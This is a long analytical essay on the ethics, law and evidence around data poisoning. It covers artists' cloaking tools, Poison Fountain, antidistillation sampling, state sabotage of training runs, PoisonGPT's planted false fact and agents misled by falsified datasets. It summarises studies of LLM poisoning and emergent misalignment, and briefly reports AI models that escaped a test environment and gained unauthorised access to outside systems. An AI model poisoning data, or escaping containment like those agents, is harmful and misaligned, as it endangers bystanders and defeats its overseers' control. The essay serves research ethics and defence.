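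In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained a model after replacing 0.001% of its training text, or one million of 100 billion tokens, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 generated articles, which cost about $5 to make. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

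Of the three, this is the closest to web-scale poisoning, because the false articles were part of the models' pretraining text. But the researchers put them there themselves, and their models were small by current standards. They estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would need 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the proportion of poisoned text matters, which is plausible here because the web is full of correct text about vaccines.

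Training a model on faulty code may change how it behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to people. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set the rate was about 6%, while the original model gave almost no such answers. The effect almost disappeared when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a security class.

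The fine-tuning result is only weak evidence about web-scale poisoning. Every fine-tuning example contained insecure code, whereas poisoned files would be a tiny share of the text in a web crawl. The model was also learning how an assistant treats a user, which raw code files don't show. Still, the makers of a code-poisoning tool can't assume that the damage will be limited to code. They can check with little effort by asking their poisoned model ordinary questions about other subjects, and a reviewer should expect to see the answers.

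### Proportion

A simple inequality shows what it would take for Nightshade to push companies towards paying for licences. A company has a financial reason to buy a licence when

*L* < *F* + *qD*

where *L* is the extra cost of licensed data over scraped data, *F* is the cost of filtering the scraped data, *q* is the chance that poison gets through anyway, and *D* is the company's loss if it does. Shan and colleagues argue that both *F* and *D* are high. A filter has to check millions or billions of pictures, and a company with a poisoned model has few options except to go back to an older version. If the filter works perfectly, the poison still acts as a "do-not-train" mark, since the company throws the picture out.

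The inequality leaves out harm to users, which affects the company's decision only if users complain, leave or sue. So a responsible design should make *D* large and the harm to users small. Poison that makes a model fail its developer's own tests does this, because the company loses a training run and never releases the model. Vaccine misinformation does the reverse, because it passes the tests and then reaches patients.

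Kulynych and colleagues formalize the design problem but leave a similar gap. The designer changes a system's inputs from *x* to *x*′, trying to keep the cost of the change, *C*(*x* → *x*′), low and the social benefit, *B*, high. The calculation assumes the company will readjust its system to the new inputs.

The researchers applied this to Leonia, a town in New Jersey where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through local streets whenever the highway was slow. Under their assumptions, Waze would start sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make chosen streets up to 75% slower to drive, it could keep the traffic out until the highway slowed to about 19 miles per hour. *B* was 1 if no cars came through and 0 if any did. They also measured how much longer residents' own trips would take. But the score did not count the effects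 on drivers stuck on the highway or on any neighbouring town that might get the traffic instead.

The paper says that a protective tool may "shift" a harm to where it does less damage. This is a reasonable aim, but somebody has to measure the harm there. Nightshade's formula also has no term for damage to the people who will use the model. That damage is hard to put in a formula, but a researcher can estimate it separately, and a paper that leaves it out hasn't shown that its tool is proportionate.

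### An artist who alters only her own work

An artist protecting her own pictures is the easiest case to defend. A style cloak affects few bystanders. Nightshade affects more, but the artist owns the pictures, she can post a notice beside them refusing their use in training, and a wrong picture from a poisoned model is rarely dangerous.

The artist who drew a dog doesn't own the concept, though. Other artists and ordinary users also need the word "dog" to work in prompts. The damage to related concepts can even spoil prompts that name another artist, who may or may not welcome it.

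Many small acts of poisoning can also add up to damage that no single artist chose. Shan and colleagues expected that unrelated groups might poison the same model, and people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. If enough of them poison enough concepts, the whole model could get worse. The risk is remote on present evidence, and the model's developer would probably notice the damage before release. Still, the tool's makers are better placed than any artist to watch for it.

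Some design choices affect people who never use an image generator. Plain mislabelling puts a false description in a picture's ALT text, the caption in a web page's code, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. The Nightshade paper considers false ALT text mostly harmless to normal users because browsers show it only when a picture fails to load. Nightshade avoids the problem by using accurate captions.

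### Poison Fountain

The group behind Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." It cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity. According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that the group's members work for major US AI companies. The insider argued that the technology has spread too widely for anyone to stop it, so only "weapons" remain.

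A website owner who joins Poison Fountain sets up their server to forward requests from suspected crawlers to its feed. The feed generates a new piece of faulty code or text for each request. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found at least one defect in 68% of them. In one code sample, a reversed condition made the program discard a value whenever there was one to save. About 42% of the text documents contained an invented fact, such as a baseball team that doesn't exist.

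Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect without website owners doing anything. Owners who join therefore let the developer decide what to feed crawlers and whom that might hurt. On the feed's own address, even a request for robots.txt returns generated content, so a crawler that checks the file there gets no instruction to stay out.

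The consent argument gives the project little support, since the project would also object to AI trained entirely on licensed data. Its real argument is that AI endangers everyone. That danger could justify much more damage than the loss of an artist's income could, but only if the damage reduces the danger, which is doubtful. Developers with good filters may avoid the damage, while careless ones may release models that write subtly broken code. People who have never used a chatbot may then depend on that code in a bank or hospital.

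In his Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such attacks count as resistance. He argues that small attacks don't affect the overall quality of AI tools, and that an effective one would have to make AI useless in at least some of its most critical applications. This is a serious problem for Poison Fountain because bystanders have the most to lose in those applications, so if the project grew large enough to matter, it would harm the people it is supposed to protect.

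The feed's reach looks small so far. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 captures of it in six monthly Common Crawl crawls. They didn't train a model on its output, so the harm it would do is still unknown. However, 93.6% of its code passed a public filter for training data, close to the 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code. The code would have to reach public repositories first, but a separate program called Slopinator automates the uploading.

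*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which studies poisoned datasets that could mislead AI systems doing research, takes the opposite position. Its researchers do not advocate such poisoning "under any circumstances", and they kept their poisoned data off the public internet and behind a password. An absolute ban makes sense for shared scientific data, because every user relies on accurate records, but it is too strict for artists who poison their own drawings.

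### A company that poisons its own outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It lets a rival copy some of an expensive model's abilities cheaply. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a defence that changes how the teacher chooses each token. The chance of choosing token *x* is proportional to

exp(log *p*(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*))

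where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the teacher gives to *x*, and τ controls how random the choice is. Δ(*x*) estimates how much a student would get worse at a task such as mathematics by learning to produce *x*. The company doesn't know which student its rival will use, so it calculates Δ with a stand-in model of its own. A larger λ means stronger poison, but eventually the teacher's answers suffer too. In the experiments, students trained on these outputs did much worse at mathematics than students trained on normal outputs from an equally accurate teacher.

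The company has a reasonable claim about consent if the rival accepted terms that forbid distillation. The claim is awkward if the company trained its own model on artists' work without asking, although that doesn't entitle the rival to copy the model. The appeal to necessity is weaker, because the company can close accounts, limit how many answers each customer gets, or go to court, while most artists have no comparable options.

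The altered outputs also go to customers who aren't copying the model. A customer who reads the model's reasoning to learn how to solve a problem could get a worse explanation, even if the final answer is right. The company could reduce this harm by altering only the answers it sends to accounts it suspects of copying, and by telling customers that it does so. People who later use the student model are at less risk, as long as its poor performance is obvious enough for the rival's tests to catch.

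### States that sabotage training runs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance if they consider it a threat to their survival. Their options range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. These are mostly forms of model sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of them to deter states from making such a bid.

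A government that sabotages a rival's AI project is not responding to the theft of its data, so it has to justify the sabotage as self-defence. That argument has some force because no court can reliably stop a powerful state's AI project. But a government can misjudge how close its rival is to a dangerous system, or whether the rival would misuse it, and sabotage could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes clear rules of escalation. It also proposes building data centres far from cities, which would limit the number of civilians at risk from a physical attack.

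Sabotage that leaves a hidden fault in the finished model can harm bystanders more than sabotage that stops the training run. A stopped run wastes the project's time and money, but a faulty model may be used in hospitals and power grids. If the developer never notices the fault, the sabotage also doesn't deter anyone.

States also influence AI through data, but for other reasons. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes Pravda, a Russian network of websites that publishes large amounts of propaganda, some of which popular chatbots repeat. The operation's purpose is to mislead the people who read those answers. A researcher whose tool plants false statements about public affairs should expect propagandists to use it, and can't call the harm to the people they mislead accidental.

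## Testing the tool without harming bystanders or breaking the law

A careless test can harm many people even if the tool would harm few in use. Researchers can test a tool on a closed laboratory copy of a model, on a simulated web or on the live internet. Tests closer to the live internet are more realistic, but their effects are harder to undo. They also carry more legal risk, because researchers need no one's permission to damage their own models, whereas a live test could damage someone else's.

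### Closed copies, simulated webs and the live internet

Most of the evidence on Nightshade and the 250-document backdoor comes from private tests, in which researchers poisoned their own copies of training data. Such tests are the best way to find out whether poison causes a fault, because researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the run. They can't show whether a crawler would collect the poison or a company would filter it out.

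A simulated web fills part of that gap. A researcher can download a saved copy of a public crawl, add altered pages to it offline, run everything through published filters, and train a small model on what remains. How reliable the result is depends on how closely those filters match the ones companies use, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

Testing working poison on the live internet is the riskiest option and often gives the weakest evidence of whether the poison caused a model's errors. A researcher can see which crawlers visit and what they download, but not whether a company trains on it. If a commercial model later draws distorted dogs, the researcher has no clean copy of the same model to compare it with, and somebody else's poison may be responsible. The researcher also can't get a page back once a crawler has copied it.

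It is usually better to test each stage separately. Researchers can publish harmless pages containing a distinctive made-up phrase to learn whether crawlers collect a site, and use a closed copy of the training process to learn what the poison does after collection. Neither test covers the company's private filters, but researchers can ask the company to test the poison against them.

Researchers also have to keep a closed test contained. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses two failures from this summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security evaluations. The lawyers ask whether a company could be liable under US hacking law when no human told the model to break in. An image generator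 can't break into other systems, but a test that involves software agents needs effective limits on their network access. Poisoned datasets and models also need clear labels, or a student may later reuse one without knowing it is poisoned.

### The flawed Linux patches

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and Android phones. Programmers propose changes, called patches, which maintainers review. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could get a security flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a small fix.

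*Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the incident for the Linux Foundation. The researchers submitted patches under two fake identities. Maintainers stopped all three of the study's flawed patches. A fourth patch entered the kernel, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

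No planted flaw reached users, so the harm was mostly to the maintainers. One of them thought the sender was a beginner and spent time explaining how to fix a patch the sender knew was bad.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper that November with scores in the top 5% of submissions. Security professionals and academics then sent the chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, objecting that the study had experimented on open-source developers. The chairs told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the work was not human-subjects research. IEEE S&P (2021) later acknowledged that the researchers should have consulted the board before the experiment, and found that they had given the board too little detail.

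The ban came in April 2021, over different patches. When the Minnesota group sent some poor-quality fixes from a new project, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and told colleagues to reject everything from the university. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions, of which 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Machek (2021), in *Re*, a reply to the Linux Foundation's report, pointed out that nobody from Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021 and asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too. This seems a fair question, although after the first experiment's deliberately bad patches, the maintainers could obviously no longer assume that a bad patch was an honest mistake.

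On 24 April, two days before withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu explained with a colleague in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Any test of vigilance has this problem. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader thought the outrage "manufactured" and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send their staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those emails and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their job.

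One compromise is to tell a project's leaders about the experiment but not the reviewers. Wu and Lu (2021) say in their withdrawal letter that they should have sought the leaders' approval first. But that approval would not satisfy the Linux kernel documentation's current *Researcher Guidelines*, which require the explicit agreement of each developer in an experiment and say that developers have not consented to receiving intentionally flawed patches. A researcher could instead recruit maintainers who agree to receive a few flawed patches at an unannounced time in the following year. The maintainers would be slightly more alert than usual, but probably not for the whole year.

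The conference's programme committee concluded that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. That seems right, since three rejected patches provide almost no evidence of how often flaws get through. The researchers could have measured that rate by having recruited reviewers check a few hundred patches.

The same problem arises when testing whether the maintainers of a public dataset would notice poisoned data. An unannounced upload wastes their time if they catch it and reaches everyone who downloads the dataset if they don't.

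### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, the start-up Mithril Security ran a live demonstration of model sabotage rather than data poisoning. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used a technique called ROME to replace a single fact stored in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

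The model's Hugging Face page told visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not reveal the false fact planted in the model, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Brigitte Tousignant, the site's head of communications, said that intentionally deceptive content broke its rules. She agreed that the origin of models was a serious problem, but noted that the demonstration worked as an advertisement. Mithril, the company that ran it, was about to launch a product for certifying where a model comes from.

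Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, replied that the change was tiny and that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew about it. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned the plan. Huynh later conceded that more coordination would have been useful.

Huynh's defence undermines the experiment, because if the downloaders knew what they were getting, the upload did not test whether a misspelt name fools anyone. Otherwise, Mithril gave unsuspecting people a rigged model.

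The technical result did not depend on the false name. Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%, though ToxiGen concerns toxic language and was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. They could have run this comparison without uploading anything. After Hugging Face disabled the first page, Mithril directed people to a copy under its own name, which still appears on Hugging Face's *Mithril Security* page. If the company had used its own name and disclosed the altered fact from the start, it would have received somewhat less publicity but had nearly the same evidence.

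### Poisoned datasets that only the agents could see

*Distributed Denial of Science* handled a similar problem better. It tested whether AI agents would find a falsified dataset online and treat it as real, using Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on five topics, including discrimination in hiring and the safety of self-driving cars. The agents looked the data up while they worked, so the results don't show how such data would affect training.

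The researchers put the falsified datasets in private repositories on four data-sharing sites, including GitHub and Hugging Face. They wrote a wrapper, a program that sits between the agent and each site's search service. The wrapper logged in with the researchers' key, so searches returned their private datasets along with the public ones. It also changed the field that marked a dataset as private. The falsified datasets therefore looked public to the agents, but nobody else could find them. To keep the test fair, one researcher falsified the data and another independently wrote the agents' instructions.

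The agents downloaded the falsified data in 84% of 450 runs. They reported the false findings without any caveat in about half of all runs, and flagged a problem with the data in only 6%.

The wrapper made the test somewhat less realistic. The agents had instructions to try it before searching the wider internet, which may have made them more likely to find the planted dataset. The researchers think the effect was small because the wrapper returned many genuine datasets too. In spot checks without the instruction, the agents still searched for datasets, but this doesn't show that they would have found the planted one.

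A private repository also can't attract downloads, complaints or a moderator's attention. Downloads would help a real attacker by making the data look trustworthy, while complaints and moderators would hinder the attack. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

The 84% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would find such data on the open web. Their behavior after downloading it is better evidence, because the file would have been the same on a public page. Agents reported the false findings without a caveat in about 59% of the runs in which they downloaded the false data.

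The design kept the public away from the data, but the agents had unrestricted internet access and could still have posted something based on the data. A stricter version would have blocked them from publishing anything.

The method would suit protective tools well. A researcher could run an open-source crawler through a similar program that swaps selected pictures for poisoned versions as they arrive. The crawler would otherwise run on the real web, and nobody else would receive the poison.

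### US law on damaging computers

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Clause (a)(5)(A) makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

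A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if, for example, it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year or could harm someone's medical care. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. Attempts count too, so a live test that fails can still be an offence. Victims with enough loss can also sue.

Poisoning a private copy raises no problem under this clause, because the owner has authorised the damage. The law is less clear about tests on a commercial service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that only tricking a model with a misleading input is unlikely to be an offence, since the model gives a wrong answer but nothing on the computer is destroyed or corrupted. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions can be unauthorised access, a separate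 offence under the same Act. It relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court asked whether the "gates" to a part of a computer are up or down. The court did not decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who plans to test someone else's service should therefore get written permission.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer.

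A researcher who tests poison to build a filter easily fits this description. One who tests it so that artists can keep using it fits less well, because the tool works only while the flaw stays open. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

### Whether posting one's own altered work is damage

No court appears to have decided whether an artist who posts poisoned pictures on her own site commits this offence.

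A prosecutor could argue that an artist who uses Nightshade violates clause (a)(5)(A), which does not require a break-in. A picture is information, and the artist's website transmits it to the company's crawler. If the company's model then draws cats when people ask for dogs, its integrity is arguably impaired, and the artist used Nightshade for that purpose. The company agreed to receive the picture but did not agree to the damage.

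Courts have limited consent in a similar way. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite *Pulte Homes* (2011), a US case in which the court held that mass emails that overwhelmed a company's systems could count as damage. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), an English court held that a firm's implied consent to receive emails did not cover a large number sent to disrupt its server.

But in both of those cases the sender pushed messages into the victim's system. The artist sends nothing until the company's crawler requests the picture, and the file does no harm while it sits on the company's disk. The company then chooses to train on it, and the company's own program changes the weights. If the company trains a model from scratch, there is no earlier model for the picture to impair.

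Intent is hard to prove against an artist who posts a clear notice, since she can say she wanted companies to leave her pictures alone. The prosecutor would also have to trace the model's defect to her pictures among millions of others.

The company may itself have broken the law. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright infringement, breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the claims that scrapers may face. This helps the artist's case but does not settle it, because the law sometimes protects wrongdoers from traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser who was shot by a spring gun in an empty farmhouse. A spoiled picture causes nothing like that harm, but false medical text could come much closer to it.

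The case against an artist who alters her own pictures and says so looks weak. It gets stronger if she licenses the pictures to a developer without disclosing the alterations. UBC Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* warns that altered pictures may end up in models whose developers had the creators' consent. The case is stronger still against someone who uploads poisoned data to another person's dataset under a false description, or who announces, as Poison Fountain does, that the aim is to inflict damage.

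Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* suggests that artists probably violate AI companies' terms of service just by using Glaze. This is doubtful for an artist who has never accepted those terms. The terms of the site where she posts the picture are more likely to matter.

### Laws against supplying attack tools

A researcher who never poisons training data may still supply a tool to people who do. Several countries treat supplying such a tool as a separate offence, and liability usually depends on what the tool is for and what the supplier intended or believed.

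Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, calls for countries to criminalise making or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, including damaging data and seriously hindering a computer system. The offence applies only if the supplier intends the program to be used for such a crime, and tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system are exempt. A style cloak may not fit this exemption because it protects a picture rather than a computer, but its primary purpose is hardly a computer crime.

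British law is stricter in that section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who supply a program believing it is likely to be used for a computer offence, as well as those who intend that use. One such offence, under section 3, is an unauthorised act that impairs a program or the reliability of data, even if the person was reckless about the impairment rather than intending it.

If a researcher writes in a paper that criminals will probably adopt a tool, and then releases it to everyone, prosecutors could use the paper as evidence against the researcher. But under their guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, which would help the makers of Glaze.

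Section 202c of the German criminal code punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making or distributing programs for that purpose. Sections 303a and 303b extend the same rule to preparations for altering data or sabotaging computers, which could cover poisoning. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the developer must have intended the program for crime, not just made one suitable for it, and that this intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing. A menu that lets users poison a named competitor's products would therefore be a legal risk as well as an ethical one.

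All three cases depend heavily on whether the artist can lawfully post her own altered pictures, which is unsettled. If she can, a tool made for that purpose is much easier to defend. Researchers should keep dated records of the intended use, the safeguards they considered and any permission they obtained, and get local legal advice before a live test or a release.

### What the EU AI Act asks of providers

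Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data. An ordinary image generator is usually not high-risk, so this article may not apply to the models that Nightshade targets. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not mention poisoned data by name.

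These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Neither article requires an artist to keep her pictures safe for training or permits her to poison them. A provider's failure to filter its data would not excuse someone who illegally damaged the model.

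## Finding out whether the tool protects anyone

A tool with almost no benefit isn't worth even a small risk to bystanders. A closed test can show that altered pictures damage a model, but an artist may still get no protection, because the people who want her pictures can clean them, train in a different way or wait for better software. A test that leaves out these responses will overstate the tool's benefit.

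"Protection" can mean at least three things. A tool might stop someone from imitating an artist's style, make companies reluctant to scrape, or mark a picture as off limits for companies that are willing to leave it alone. The evidence is quite different for each.

### The second-mover advantage

An artist must choose how to alter a picture before she posts it, and she can't change copies that others have already taken. Someone who trains on a copy chooses a method later and can study the artist's tool first. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) explains what this second-mover advantage means for tools that protect photos of faces.

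Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds. In each round, users post newly altered photos, and the trainer may use everything collected so far. If the trainer discovers a method that copes with all the alterations from earlier rounds, it can use the old photos and ignore the new ones. So each alteration has to withstand every method invented later, for as long as the face stays recognisable. That could be a long time, since a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. Improving the tool only helps with new photos, which is why the researchers expect no "arms race".

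"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tests Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photos to prevent face recognition. It uses photos of celebrities and repeats each experiment with 20 different people as the protected user. A trainer could defeat both tools by waiting for a newer model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition model from March 2021. LowKey failed against a model based on OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. A more active trainer could also defeat the tools by running public photos through them and using the results to teach a model to ignore the alterations. Such a trainer could also detect altered photos almost perfectly.

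Most of this applies to art too, but delay helps an artist more than it helps someone hiding from facial recognition. An illustrator who is losing clients benefits if nobody can imitate her until next year, whereas a stalker who identifies a face a year late can still do great harm. A tool's makers could reasonably claim to delay imitation rather than prevent it, but they would need to show that the delay is real.

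### Whether a style cloak stops an imitator

Two of the same researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later helped test three tools for artists: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and protected 18 pictures by each, using each tool at its strongest setting. They then acted as a forger, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either without trying to get round the protection or with one of four methods for doing so. Three of the methods only clean the pictures with ordinary image software before training. The fourth is more complex and needs access to the model's internals.

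For comparison, the researchers also made imitations from the artists' unprotected pictures. Paid online raters saw one imitation of each kind and chose the better one, judging quality and style separately. Each artist had ten prompts with five raters per prompt, so the forger's success rate for one artist on either question was

*s* = *k* / (10 × 5)

where *k* is the number of judgments that favoured the imitation from protected art. If the protection does nothing, raters can't tell the two kinds apart and *s* is about 50%. If the protection works very well, *s* is close to zero.

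With the most effective method, the median success rate was above 40% for each tool, which leaves only a little protection. The method worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). That matters because the Glaze team had criticised an earlier removal method for working poorly on artists the model didn't already know. A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best image did better than one who had unprotected art but only one try.

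The results are perhaps more worrying when forgers don't try to remove the protection. Raters preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time, while the Glaze team's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Artists can't control which fine-tuning script a forger uses, and Hönig and colleagues think the gap came from a slightly different script, a standard one from Hugging Face.

The study is small, and most raters were probably not experts in art. The researchers wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposes the tools' limits. Protection also varied greatly among the ten artists, and the tools don't let an artist check how well her style is protected.

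The Glaze team tested the most effective method and agreed that it greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. But the team found that removing the protection also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art, because an image model replaces many of the original pixels with predicted ones. The protection is easier to remove from art with flat colours and smooth surfaces. The team, which had heard about the results before publication, responded with version 2.1. Its website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2 but lists no changes since version 2.1 to resist an attack.

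*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, achieved mainly by changing how the model trains. The paper studies textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one new "word" for an object or style. With the paper's method, the model learned about as well from pictures altered by any of six poisons as from clean ones. This independently supports the second-mover argument, because an artist can't know how someone will train on her pictures.

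Removing the protection from a picture may no longer take a specialised method. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave ordinary image-editing models a short instruction to clean up protected pictures in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026). They tested this on six protection schemes in eight case studies, four of which compared the models with specialised removal methods.

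| Scheme and purpose | What the researchers measured | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against faked faces | Faces that a faking program could reproduce | 0% | 78% |
| SIREN, for tracing pictures used in fine-tuning | Generated images that still carried the trace | 100% | 2% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |
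| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| Mist, a style cloak | Imitations with the right artist among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |

The title is somewhat stronger than these results support. The VINE and Tree-Ring watermarks mostly survived, although a simpler edit designed for VINE removed its watermark. Mist was the only style cloak tested, and the researchers didn't test Glaze or Nightshade.

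The Mist result also has weaknesses. The artist was Van Gogh, whose work image generators have already learned well, and the sample was 19 pictures. An automatic classifier judged the style, though Hönig and colleagues avoided such scores because earlier work had found them unreliable for this purpose. Pleimling and colleagues used human raters, but only 21, and the images were of cats. In more than 80% of comparisons, the raters thought images based on pictures cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the concept better than images based on unprotected pictures. GPT-4o may simply have redrawn the cats attractively, which would suit someone who wants cats but could remove the brushwork that an imitator is trying to copy.

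Still, larger and newer models usually removed more, as one would expect if trainers can defeat a scheme by waiting for better models. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen two of the schemes by training them against the image editor. The editor still defeated the first on 83% of a small set of faces and completely removed the second's trace.

A researcher with a new cloak should test it against ordinary image editors and several training scripts before claiming that it protects artists. Human judges should include some artists, and the results should include the outcome for the worst-protected artists as well as the average. Someone outside the team should also try to break the cloak, since the Glaze team's original tests missed a problem that a standard script revealed.

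### Whether imperfect protection is worse than none

Hönig and colleagues say the tools give artists a "false sense of security". An artist who trusts a weak tool may post work she would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off. The researchers who built the removal tool LightShed make the same complaint about Glaze and Nightshade in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025).

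The Glaze team replies that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are imperfect too, and people are right to use them. Imitation harms artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good even if somebody breaks it later. The team also thinks its critics underestimate artists, most of whom know they will have to update the tool and treat their pictures again.

The comparison with virus scanners is only partly right. Like a scanner that misses some viruses, a cloak that a determined forger can remove may still stop a lazy one. But updating a scanner protects the whole computer from then on, while updating Glaze does nothing for copies that people have already saved. A forger can keep those copies until there is a way to remove the old cloak, and 20 old pictures may be enough to imitate a style.

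The harm from false security depends on how many extra pictures artists post. Suppose an artist would post *n* pictures anyway and posts *m* more because she trusts the tool, which fails on a share *f* of them. Without the tool, an imitator can use *n* pictures. With it, the imitator can use *f*(*n* + *m*), so the tool reduces the number only if

*m*/*n* < (1 − *f*)/*f*

If the tool fails on half of the pictures, the artist would have to post twice as many before she was worse off, but if it fails on 90%, posting about 11% more is enough. This estimate is rough, because an imitator doesn't need every picture and *f* depends on the imitator. It also leaves out the hours of computing and the visible marks on her art, which she has to accept whether or not the tool works.

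None of these studies measured *m*. Nearly all the artists in the Glaze survey already posted their work online, so most of them probably don't post much more because of the tool. Artists who have kept their best work offline could lose a lot if they post it because they trust the tool and the tool fails. Researchers could study this by giving artists different descriptions of a tool's reliability and asking what they would post.

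The critics' technical claims are right for the versions they tested. Anyone with moderate skill could get round Glaze 1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using methods that mostly existed before the tools came out, so even the benefit of delay was doubtful. The evidence also supports the critics' warning that later updates can't protect old pictures. But it doesn't show that artists as a group are worse off with Glaze than without it, or how much the current version helps against people who make no effort to remove the cloak, who may be the majority.

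The Glaze team's position is therefore defensible if the team describes the tool modestly. It can support the claim that the tool makes imitation harder for some people, but an artist who hears only that the tool protects her style may take risks that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Whether poison deters scraping

Ben Zhao told Michigan Public (2023) that Nightshade wouldn't help against models that had already trained on an artist's work, but said it would break future ones. A company will pay for licences or leave pictures alone only if it fears that its models will break, and it has less to fear the better it can filter out poisoned images.

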